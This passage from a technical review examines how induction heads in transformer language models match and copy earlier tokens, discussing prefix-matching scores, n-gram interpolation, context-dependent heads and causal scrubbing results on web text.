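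There is a good argument for ranking heads by attention, but it is a weaker reason to assume that every selected head copies. GPT-2 small contains two heads that attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, making those names less likely. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from becoming too confident. No measure of attention could distinguish them from heads that copy. If a head of this kind also matched prefixes, an attention-only score would label it an induction head even though it makes the repeated token less likely. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* takes the more careful approach of computing both prefix-matching and copying scores.

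The copying score takes little compute, and it seems worth calculating for any claim about what a head contributes to the prediction. But it reflects only the head's direct effect on the logits. It would not have revealed that the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit pass information to other heads.

### Better copying with fewer induction heads

*Copy-Paste Language Models* shows that the number of induction heads is not a reliable measure of how well a model can copy. The paper adds a separate copying component to the end of an otherwise standard transformer. This component scores the earlier positions in the text rather than the whole vocabulary. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, much as an attention head does, and predicts the tokens at the highest-scoring positions. For each prediction, a learned gate sets how much weight to give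 the copying component's output and how much to give the transformer's ordinary output.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the component, then tested them on a random sequence followed by a copy of itself. With 128 tokens in total, the modified models had 4 induction heads scoring above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. Yet the modified models that could attend to the whole text in at least some layers predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested. The standard models got worse as the two copies moved further apart. With 2,048 tokens in total, the standard model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, while guessing evenly across the vocabulary would have given 10.8. The model was therefore confidently predicting wrong tokens, even though the sequence was well within the length it had trained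 on.

The added component does what the second head would otherwise do in the two-head mechanism. The rest of the network presumably still has to mark each position with the token before it, since otherwise the keys would contain nothing for the query to match. A count of induction heads doesn't include the added component because it isn't an attention head in the ordinary layers.

This design is unusual, and more induction heads may still mean better copying in ordinary transformers. But the standard models' failure at 2,048 tokens is reason for caution there too. A model can have a dozen heads that pass the test on a short sequence and still be unable to copy a long one. A prefix-matching score describes one head at a certain length. Whether the whole model can copy is easy to check directly by measuring its loss on the second copy.

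### What a high score says about real text

If a head has high prefix-matching and copying scores, it is reasonable to expect that when a long name or quotation is repeated word for word in a news article, the head will attend to the continuation of the first occurrence and make it more likely. The two-head mechanism does not depend on the tokens being random. Pouw and colleagues' heads also appeared to match prefixes in meaningful prompts, and Xu's ablation did disproportionate harm on web pages where the right token was already in the text. Both studies have problems, but their results support the same expectation. The expectation can still fail for a particular head. Two of GPT-2 small's name movers score high on prefix matching, yet at the final "to" in Wang and colleagues' sentences they attend mostly to "Mary" and not to the word that followed the earlier "to". If only a head's attention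 has been measured, we can predict that it will probably attend to the right token, but its effect on the output still has to be checked.

A head's score on random tokens does not measure how much of its work is verbatim repetition. Nine tenths of its effect could come from tracking names or topics and one tenth from verbatim repetition, and its score could still be close to 1. A low score is not a reason to dismiss a head either. The informal GPT-2 small result suggests that some low-scoring heads depend heavily on context, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens, might not respond to a random string at all.

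Verbatim repetition is also the easy case. When a sequence of distinct random tokens is repeated, each token in the second copy has exactly one earlier continuation, so a head that finds the match has found the correct next token. In a news article, "the" may have had forty different continuations by the end of the first page, so finding an earlier occurrence does little to predict the next token.

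## What do induction heads predict when a word has had several different continuations?

The first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it mentions "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicted each token of that paragraph at the start and at the end of the short stage of training in which induction heads appear. Most of the changes came at repeated tokens. By the end, the model was much better at predicting the last of the four tokens in " The Dursleys", a sequence that occurs several times. But it had become worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

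This example is one paragraph of one novel, and Olsson and colleagues call it "a single piece of anecdata". But the mistake is what one would expect from a head that copies whatever followed the word last time. It rarely shows up on repeated random tokens, where the earlier continuation is normally the right one.

If we take the two-head mechanism literally, each key encodes only the one previous token. At a new "Mrs", every position that comes after an earlier "Mrs" therefore matches the query equally well, and the head spreads its attention evenly over them. After two cases of "Mrs Dursley" and one of "Mrs Potter", two thirds of that attention goes to "Dursley" and one third to "Potter". This amounts to a bigram model, a table of how often each token has followed each other token, built from the text so far. The table doesn't reflect what the sentence is about, which determines whether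 "San" is followed by "Antonio" or "Francisco".

### Heads that attend to different repetitions

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied a cluster of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and another about equally to all of them. A fourth head also attended to all the repetitions, but its attention extended to the tokens around each continuation. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

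They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that every word had different continuations in different versions, and gave the model each version three times in random order. One head at first attended evenly to all the past continuations of a word. After three phrases, it attended mainly to continuations from earlier copies of the version it was currently reading. So some induction heads spread their attention evenly over past continuations, but others do not. This was a short study of attention patterns in one model, and it did not test whether any of these heads affected the prediction.

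### Sequences in which the context decides

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, did test this. It used sequences in which a token's continuation depends on the chunk it belongs to. Suppose a sequence runs through the chunks "lamp river seven", "river seven lamp" and "seven river lamp" in random order. "River" leads to "seven" in the first two chunks and to "lamp" in the third. A head that averages over everything that has followed "river" can't distinguish these cases, but the token before "river" often determines which continuation is right.

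The actual sequences used random tokens from the model's vocabulary. For the simpler version, the researchers arranged eight tokens in four different orders, then repeated each arrangement eight times, shuffling the order in which the arrangements appeared, for a total of 256 tokens. For the harder version, they combined chunks of four tokens into four longer patterns. A model could predict the first token of the next chunk only by tracking the longer pattern.

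Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. The researchers identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens, then checked how often each head that passed attended to a continuation from the right kind of chunk. Some, which they call adaptive heads, got better at this as the sequence went on. These were mostly in later layers, while static heads, which did not improve, were in earlier layers.

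Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect in any of the models. So the models needed their induction heads for this task. But the experiment removed adaptive and static heads together, so it can't show that the adaptive ones supplied the correct choice. The researchers also found heads outside the induction group that learned to attend to the right context.

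### Where the context comes from

For a head to favour the right "river", its keys must carry information about more than one previous token. To find where this information comes from, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to determine whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before it. On the simpler sequences, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads.

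One of them, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, looks like an ordinary previous-token head, since it always attends one position back. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to attend to the ones from the right kind of chunk.

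The proposed explanation is that previous-token heads work in a chain. An early head copies information from position 1 to position 2, and a later one copies what is now at position 2, including what came from position 1, to position 3. This lets a head that attends only one token back pass on context from further away. The induction head kept finding continuations after the removal, so other heads must also have been marking positions with the previous token.

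The team also removed all the context-matching heads at once. This made both the models' predictions and the induction heads' attention to the right context much worse, while removing random heads did far less damage. This is weaker evidence, because some context-matching heads are previous-token heads, and removing them all may also break ordinary one-token matching. The researchers report similar results in four other small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families.

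### San Antonio or San Francisco

Saanum and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on natural sentences. In one, the narrator saw the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and the text ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". At this last "San", an adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average over 16 such sentences, each with its two examples in either order.

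A head can find the right continuation in the synthetic sequences by matching a longer stretch of text, because the preceding tokens repeat exactly, but this doesn't work for these sentences. "liked San" has not occurred before, so the reader has to connect the Alamo with San Antonio. Another sentence mentions Stephen Hawking and Stephen King, and the right continuation depends on which of the two someone in the mood for fiction would read.

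The check measured only attention, with no ablation, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive head supplies the answer. Earlier layers may already have identified the city as San Antonio. The head's query would then contain that information, and the head would attend to "Antonio" because of it.

### Longer matches as weighted counts

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact account of what such a circuit can compute for longer matches, using sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. An n-gram model predicts such sequences by counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the same k tokens. When k is large, exact matches are rare, and a model that relies on them gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet occurred. Engineers dealt with this problem decades ago by smoothing the counts, either by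 mixing in counts for shorter contexts or by adding a small amount to every count.

D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer, attention-only transformer can do both. Its first layer has k heads, which copy forward the tokens one, two and up to k steps back. Its second layer has a single induction head, which compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. The model then gives token m the probability

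$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}$$

M is a set of places in the context, such as "the last token" or "the last two tokens". N_M is the number of earlier contexts that match the current one at exactly those places, and N_M(m) is the number of those followed by m. The induction head's attention weights determine a separate weight β for each place, and β_M is the sum of the weights for the places in M. |V| is the vocabulary size. The terms with κ come from a start-of-sequence token and are zero if there isn't one.

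In other words, every earlier position casts a vote for the token that stands there, and the vote grows exponentially with the number of context tokens that match. Take this invented text, with k = 2, the same β for both places and no start token:

"met Mrs Dursley saw Mrs Dursley with Mrs Potter with Mrs"

The current context is "with Mrs". Both occurrences of "Dursley" come after "Mrs" but not after "with Mrs", so one word of their context matches and each gets a weight of e^β. "Potter" comes after "with Mrs", so both words match and it gets e^(2β). Neither word matches for the other six eligible positions, which each get a weight of 1. If e^β is 10, the total weight is 20 for "Dursley", 100 for "Potter" and 6 for everything else, so the probability of "Potter" is 100/126, or 0.79.

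| e^β | Dursley | Potter | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |

At the top of the table, the context has no effect and the probabilities are just word frequencies. As β grows, the one long match outweighs the two short ones. A head that matched only "Mrs" would favour "Dursley" by two to one, however large β was. In the limit of very large β, only exact matches count, and the head becomes an n-gram counter. Earlier theoretical work on induction heads had mostly studied this limit.

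D'Angelo and colleagues also show that, when β is the same for every place, the formula equals a mixture of n-gram models of different lengths. In the example, at e^β = 10, counts over two-word matches get 64% of the weight, counts over one-word matches get 29% and plain word frequency gets 7%. The transformer's weights depend on how many matches of each length the text contains, whereas in Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, an engineer fixes them in advance.

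The same rule covers cases with no long match. If the example ended in "for Mrs" instead of "with Mrs", no earlier context would match both words. "Dursley" would then get 20 votes, "Potter" 10 and everything else 6, so the head would fall back on the one-word count. N-gram modellers call this backoff and had to write an explicit rule for it, but here it follows from the weighting. Unlike the classical methods, the transformer also counts matches with gaps, so an earlier context that agrees on the second-last token but not the last still gets some weight.

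### Doubt and the start token

None of this helps predict the first "Mrs Potter". Until then, "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley", so every way of weighting the earlier cases predicts "Dursley". To do better, the head has to give some probability to a word that hasn't yet followed "Mrs".

In the proof, the start token has the same content in every text and favours no particular word, so attention to it spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. This works like adding a small fixed number, called a pseudo-count, to the count of every possible continuation. If the start token has as much weight as half a full match, two cases of "Mrs Dursley" give "Dursley" a probability of about 2/2.5, or 0.8, and leave 0.2 for everything else. After ten cases, the probability of "Dursley" would be about 0.95.

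Elhage and colleagues saw that induction heads in trained language models also attend to the first token when they find no match. But in those models other components also contribute to the logits, and the head reads almost nothing from the first token. Attending to the first token therefore probably weakens the head's contribution and leaves more of the prediction to the rest of the model. The effect is similar to, but not the same as, the even spread over the vocabulary that the proof describes.

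The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens and contexts of two tokens. Without a start token, the trained models gave weight to partial matches, as predicted. With a start token, they used pseudo-counts and came close to the best possible predictor. In a third setting, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, which makes partial matches more informative. The models then combined the two methods and beat every fixed pseudo-count the researchers tried. They also gave more weight to the most recent token than to the one before it. A standard transformer with an MLP block learned the same two-stage circuit. The researchers did not examine pretrained language models, and left large models and natural text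 to future work.

### Longer matches in larger models

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, had already found similar behaviour in a richer setting. They generated artificial languages from random finite automata, simple machines that move between states and emit a symbol at each step. They trained models to continue a set of strings from a language the model had not seen. Smoothed n-gram models approximated the transformers' predictions well. The transformers also contained what the researchers call n-gram heads, which match several preceding tokens, whereas a basic induction head matches only one.

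The researchers then built such heads into models with 340 million parameters and trained them on SlimPajama, a large collection of ordinary text. In the best case, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell by 6.7%, which is equivalent to a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats per token. Matching longer stretches is evidently useful on ordinary text, and at least some of the models had not fully learned to do it on their own. The result doesn't establish that pretrained models contain n-gram heads.

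Apart from the causal scrubbing experiments, the broadest evidence that pretrained heads match more than one token comes from Mistral-7B. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 of the model's heads on 100 passages from four novels. For each earlier token a head could attend to, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens just before it matched the most recent tokens of the text. He then divided the attention the token received by the head's average attention at that distance. The ratio was 1.71 after a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones.

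Oskin describes this as the same exponential rule that D'Angelo and colleagues found, but the fit is rather loose. With equal weights, each further matching token should multiply the attention by the same factor, but here the second token more than doubles it and the third adds only about a fifth. The formula can fit this pattern if the third token back has a small β. A similar limit appears in small masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that the induction score rose from 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours to 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two, while more neighbours added almost nothing.

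The length of the match explains only part of what the Mistral heads do. Oskin picked out 16 heads that often attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word or to its surroundings, and tested the rule of copying whatever followed the occurrence these heads attend to. Adding this rule to a basic predictor of Mistral's top choice improved the predictor's agreement with Mistral by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the latest occurrence instead improved agreement by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best method that used only the text improved it by about 1 point.

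In most cases where the heads were right and the longest match was wrong, the token before the occurrence they chose did not match. At "said the", for example, they chose an occurrence hundreds of tokens back, "said my convict to the", which was followed by "sergeant". Some of these cases might be matches with gaps. In another of Oskin's examples, "to pay the" and "to tell the" share a "to" that his count of consecutive tokens leaves out. But a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens did no better than the longest match. So the heads seem to respond to something about the scene or the people in it, as in the San Antonio sentences. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so this evidence too is about where they attend and how well that predicts the model's output.

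### Word lists with one continuation or several

Bajaj and colleagues ablated heads in a study modelled on human memory experiments. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common English words in random order, followed by the list's middle word again. They then measured the probability that the models assigned to each word in the list as the next word, averaging over 5,000 shuffled lists to cancel out associations such as "blue" and "sky".

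The repeated word has only one earlier continuation, yet the models rarely predicted that continuation with any confidence. The base version of Gemma-2-9b gave it the highest probability, about 7%. Llama-3.1-8B gave it about 0.1%, less than the 0.2% it would get if probability were spread evenly over the list. The base version of Mistral-7B was more likely to repeat the word itself than to predict the continuation. Models that copy long repeated strings well can evidently give little weight to a single matching word, as one would expect if longer matches affect the prediction more.

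Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores nearly eliminated the effect in several models. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the probability fell from about 0.4% to 0.02%, while removing 100 random heads left it slightly higher than before. The evidence is weaker in base Gemma, where the probability fell from 7% to 0.2% without the induction heads, but also fell to 0.5% without the random ones. Removing 30 heads instead of 100 showed a clearer difference, with a probability of 0.2% without the induction heads and 2.2% without the random ones.

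The same study's few-shot task, in which the model copies the last of ten lists of letters, is a better test of how well a model picks the right continuation from several. Each list uses 14 of the same 25 letters, so a given letter appears in about five of the nine earlier lists, usually with a different letter after it. Intact instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen still predicted the correct next letter 98% and 97% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads reduced Llama's accuracy to 28%, compared with 90% when the researchers removed random heads instead. Qwen's accuracy fell to zero with 50 induction heads removed, while removing random heads did not reduce it until 100 were removed, when it also fell to zero.

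The heads are clearly important here, but the task doesn't show how they select the right letter. Matching a longer sequence would work, and so would favoring the most recent occurrence, because the list to be copied is the last one in the prompt.

### Extension or replacement?

Matching longer sequences extends the original description of induction heads. In the formula of D'Angelo and colleagues, the basic induction head, which matches a single token, is the case k = 1, and the earlier and later heads keep the same roles. Elhage and colleagues had already observed a variant that matched more than one token. However, the shorthand [A][B] ... [A] → [B] should not be read as a prediction of the output, because when A has had several continuations, the output is a weighted vote among them, with weights that differ from head to head.

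The evidence for this is strongest on the most artificial text. The proof covers an idealised transformer, the cleanest training runs used five tokens, and the ablations in pretrained models used random sequences and shuffled lists. For novels, the only evidence is attention patterns, although most of the relevant heads in a 7-billion-parameter model do favour longer matches.

The original mechanism can explain why "Antonio" and "Francisco" are both candidates, since both have followed "San", and how one of them gets copied. Neither that mechanism nor a longer prefix explains why the model chooses "Antonio". Removing the adaptive heads would test whether they make the choice. If the model were still just as likely to write "Antonio", the selection would have to happen somewhere else, and the heads would only be attending to a word the model was already going to produce. Saanum and colleagues'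 16 sentences would be enough for a first attempt at this experiment.

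## How much of an induction head's effect on ordinary text does the two-head mechanism explain?

According to the two-head mechanism, an induction head's query comes from the current token, its key comes from a previous-token head, and the content it copies comes from the attended token itself. If the head uses nothing else on web text, corrupting its other inputs should not make the model's predictions worse.

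Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for this kind of test and applied it to a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The original account recovered 35% of what the induction heads contribute, and a more complicated account recovered 86%. Both figures apply only to selected tokens in that one model, and the researchers later rejected their initial interpretation of them.

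### Swapping activations between texts

Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about which computations in a model matter for some behaviour. The experimenter replaces every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the same component's activation on another, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before, so worse predictions mean that the hypothesis has left out something useful.

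The method also allows swaps between activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if a component supposedly records only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for 8. Only the last induction experiment used such swaps. The others replaced only activations that were supposed to be irrelevant.

Redwood Research preferred to replace a component's activation with one from another text, rather than with zero or a mean, because the claim under test is that the component carries no useful information about the current text. Even if that is true, the model might still need the component's output to look normal. Zero, or an average over many texts, may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, and they may respond to it in ways unrelated to missing information. An activation from another text is normal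 but unrelated to the right answer for the current text.

### The text and the baseline

The model had eight heads in each layer. The researchers picked out two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by looking at attention patterns. They ran the tests on 300-token stretches of OpenWebText.

The researchers measured the loss only after certain tokens, which they chose by comparing two simple predictors. One used only how often each token follows the current one in general. The other started from the same probabilities and adjusted them according to what had followed the current token earlier in the same text. They selected a token if the adjustment lowered the average loss by more than a small threshold. They did not check whether induction would give the right answer in any particular case, so the test includes places where copying would be a mistake.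 A good hypothesis therefore has to explain when the heads don't copy as well as when they do.

On these examples the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from other texts raised the loss to 0.213, so the two heads lower the loss by 0.053. This is small in absolute terms. A loss of 0.160 corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 for the right token, and a loss of 0.213 to about 0.81, so the model usually predicts well after these tokens even without the heads.

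Every later result is a share of that 0.053:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

The loss is 0.160 for the original model (L_original), 0.213 with the heads removed (L_removed), and L_scrubbed after the swaps that a hypothesis permits. If L_scrubbed is 0.180, the hypothesis recovers (0.213 − 0.180) / (0.213 − 0.160), or 62%, of the loss increase caused by removing the heads. The result can be negative if the swaps raise the loss more than removing the heads does, or above 100% if they lower it below L_original.

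The choice of tokens makes the hypotheses look somewhat better. When the researchers measured the loss after every token, not just the ones on the list, the recovered share was lower.

### The original account on web text

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". According to the two-head account, the induction head matches the new "urs" against the mark on the earlier "ley" and copies "ley". The researchers tested the three parts of this account separately and then together.

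- **Values.** The head copies only the attended token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has changed it. When the researchers replaced everything the first layer had added, 90% of the benefit survived.
- **Keys.** The key depends only on the previous-token head, which always attends one position back. To test this strictly, the researchers took that head's attention pattern from another text and let real content through only from the previous position. This recovered 79%.
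- **Queries.** The query depends only on the current token's embedding. This recovered 51%.

With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered 35% of the benefit, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The result did not surprise the researchers, who had asked some of the people behind Olsson and colleagues' paper to predict it. Those predictions were roughly right, so even people who had popularised the two-head account did not think its strict form was complete.

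### Repairing the account

First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way. An induction head trained alongside them would learn to read the changed vector. For the first repair, the researchers therefore let every first-layer head contribute, but took all the attention patterns from another text so that only each head's usual effect got through. This raised the total to 62%.

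Next they allowed queries and keys to use three consecutive tokens instead of one. At "Mrs. Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier "Dursley", and an induction head might respond more strongly to a double match. The total rose to 76%. Of the combinations of positions they tried, three tokens for both queries and keys was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

The test itself caused part of the next problem. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. In a passage about American politics, one of them attended from " Democratic" to all the earlier copies of " Democratic". Because first-layer heads read only embeddings, attending to an earlier copy of a token produces the same output as attending to the token itself. But the test swapped in attention patterns from other texts, which point to unrelated words in the current text. This turned a head's output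 into nonsense, even though the head's original behavior was consistent with the hypothesis.

Leaving three such heads and the previous-token head alone brought the total to 91%. The researchers were unhappy with this version because it specified so little about what those four heads do. They replaced it with the more specific claim that the three heads could be treated as if they always attended to the current token. That version recovered 86%, the figure in Redwood Research's summary. The claim is an approximation, since the same head also attended from " GOP" to " Democratic" and " Party".

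The last refinement accounted for the previous-token head not always attending to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe took up two tokens, it skipped from "ve" back to "I". After "a" or "an", it tended to attend two tokens back. The researchers wrote a crude rule to sort positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps only between positions of the same type. This raised the total explained to 89%.

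| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Usual effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left alone | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
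| Exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The last two versions build on the three-token version, not on the one that left four heads alone.

### How wrong was the original account?

Despite the low figure of 35%, the table doesn't support the idea that induction heads do something quite different from what Elhage and colleagues described. Most of the error was in the queries, which improved from 51% to 97%. Of those 46 points, 35 came from better accounting for how the current token's identity reaches the query, both directly and through first-layer heads. Only 11 came from letting the query use the two tokens before the current one, though a different order of repairs might divide the improvement differently. So the head was mostly matching on the current token, but in an altered form.

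The fairest test of the original idea would keep single-token matching and fix everything else, but the researchers report no figure for that combination. It should fall between 62% and 86%. The second version, which matches one token but mishandles the heads that attend to copies, reaches 62%. The version that fixes this problem and matches three tokens reaches 86%.

The joint figures also look worse than the separate ones because errors in the queries, keys and values seem to compound almost independently. Multiplying the three separate figures gives the joint figure to within two percentage points in every row. For the original account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. An account that was 90% right about each part would score only about 73% overall.

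A more serious reservation, even about the high scores, is that these hypotheses specify which paths through the model carry important information but not what the model computes from it. *Causal scrubbing*, a longer write-up of the same work, makes this point explicitly about one of its early induction hypotheses. A head could pass the final test if everything it needs is in the last three tokens, whether it compares those tokens for exact matches, for similarity, or in some way nobody has thought of. The 86% score shows where the information comes from, but the evidence that the head looks for matches comes from other sources, including the attention patterns and Elhage and colleagues' analysis of the weights.

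### What does a recovered-loss percentage mean?

A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically correct if the result had been 95%. With much lower figures, they could not tell whether an explanation was useful or too incomplete to be worth anything. They suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model.

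The percentage is hard to interpret partly because it depends on what counts as 0%. In a second experiment, Redwood Research studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The baseline there was the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers, which is very high for a confident model. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, but the scrubbed model's loss was still 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave the same probability would have had a loss of 0.573. The induction experiments avoid this problem because their baseline is the same language model without its induction heads. The 72% from the parentheses experiment can therefore hardly be compared with the 76% from the induction experiments.

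A percentage based on average loss can also overstate how much a hypothesis explains. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a false hypothesis recovers the full loss because the swaps lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. A commenter on the original work gave the example of a model that has learned to output sin(x) and is tested on data where the right answer is always zero. A scrubbed model that outputs cos(x) has the same average squared error, although it gives a different answer for almost every x.

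Something similar could happen with induction heads. If a swap made the heads copy more readily, the model would do better where copying is right and worse where it is wrong, so its average loss might barely change. Comparing the two models' losses on each example would reveal this, and researchers at Redwood Research later began to do so. Redwood also warns that a hypothesis can score too well by leaving out components that suppress a behaviour, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. These components hurt performance when the behaviour gives the right answer, so scrubbing them can hide other gaps in the explanation.

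People also disagree about how strict the test of an explanation should be. One commenter liked the method but worried that it was too strict about what counts as a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, took the opposite view in a later comment. He wrote that the experiments had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people claimed, and that the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad. The results helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models, such as a network trained on modular arithmetic, had held up well under the same kind of test.

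Shlegeris is right that the strict two-head account is incomplete on web text, however one reads the percentages, because the same model did far better on the same examples when the heads could use the extra information. How incomplete it is depends on whether a head that reads an altered form of the current token counts as a departure from the account. It seems more natural to treat that as an implementation detail and matching on several tokens as the substantive addition.

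### Longer prefixes

Other results suggest the same addition. D'Angelo and colleagues' smoothed n-gram estimates show how one head can combine matches of different lengths, and *causal scrubbing* notes that induction heads make stronger predictions when several tokens in a row match an earlier passage.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 small by another method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The researchers applied this method to the output of attention layers, found features for induction, and asked why a model would need so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. The features suggested that some heads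 respond to short matches and others mainly to longer ones, and further tests supported this.

### Pointer arithmetic

The two heads keep their original roles when matching a longer prefix, but not in a route that some researchers call pointer arithmetic and have reported seeing in GPT-2. This route relies on positions instead of marks. The text "lamp river seven cloud lamp" can serve as an example.

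1. At the second "lamp", in position 5, an early head attends to the earlier "lamp" in position 1.
2. It copies the position of that token, so the vector at position 5 now contains "position 1".
3. A later head turns this into a query for the next position, 2.
4. It attends to "river" and copies it.

In the two-head mechanism, an earlier head does the preparation at "river" by marking that token with "lamp". In pointer arithmetic, the preparation happens at the current token, and "river" doesn't need to be marked. Both mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and a perfect prefix-matching score. An experimenter could tell them apart by swapping what the early heads wrote at "river" or at the current token.

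Redwood's experiment provides little evidence about this route because its model could hardly have used it. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector at the start, where any head can read it and pass it on. Redwood's model added positions only when computing queries and keys. Its heads could use position to decide where to attend, but the values they copied didn't include it, so an early head had no direct way to pass "position 1" to a later one. The two-head mechanism might well therefore explain a different, possibly lower, share of the heads' effect in GPT-2.

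### What heads do across training text

Causal scrubbing tests how the induction heads work at places where induction is likely to help. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, started from the training text to study what else the heads do. They too used a two-layer, attention-only model. It had 16 heads and was trained on part of the Pile, a large mixture of web text, books, papers and code.

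For each head, they replaced its output with an average, ran the model on 100,000 samples of training text, and collected the 1,000 tokens where the loss rose most. A program then tried to explain each of these tokens, using the following categories in order:

- **Induction.** The right token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and an induction head attends most strongly to the earlier copy of that token.
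- **Bracket matching.** The right token closes something that an earlier token opened. The researchers included quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor" as well as brackets.
- **Skip n-grams.** The right token belongs to a common combination with gaps in it.
- **N-grams.** The right token completes a common phrase.

The researchers named each head after the category that explained the most of its tokens. By this measure, two second-layer heads were induction heads, which agreed with their scores on the usual test. Two first-layer heads were previous-token heads, one attended to the current token, and the other eleven mostly completed memorised phrases or matched brackets. The program explained 98% of the tokens for one bracket-matching head, but only 43.2% and 23.4% for two others. By the end of training, the categories covered almost all the tokens of every head, although for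 some heads the researchers had to go through the remaining tokens by hand.

The two induction heads had their largest effects mainly where the text repeated itself, which agrees with the standard picture. This is also some evidence against the objection that such heads perform induction only on random tokens, where there is nothing else to use.

But the method favours that result in two ways. First, it considers only the 1,000 tokens where removing the head did the most damage, an average of one for every hundred of the 100,000 samples. A head could be indispensable for completing a repeated name a few times in a long document, and make small adjustments of a different kind throughout the rest. Those adjustments would never reach the top 1,000, even if their combined effect were larger. Second, the order of the categories favours induction. If a common phrase such as "United States" occurs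 twice, and the head attends to the earlier "States", the program counts the second "States" as induction, although a memorised phrase would explain it equally well.

The two induction heads also specialize differently. The researchers estimated how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in each head's weights, which they treat as a measure of how much the head has learned. The two heads had almost the same value on the general training text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. The tokens where that head mattered most included more punctuation and special characters, while the other head's tokens were less tied to syntax. The researchers trust the order of these estimates more than the exact values. The prefix-matching score would not show this difference, because it is measured on random sequences, which contain neither code nor prose.

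### How GPT-2's heads compare

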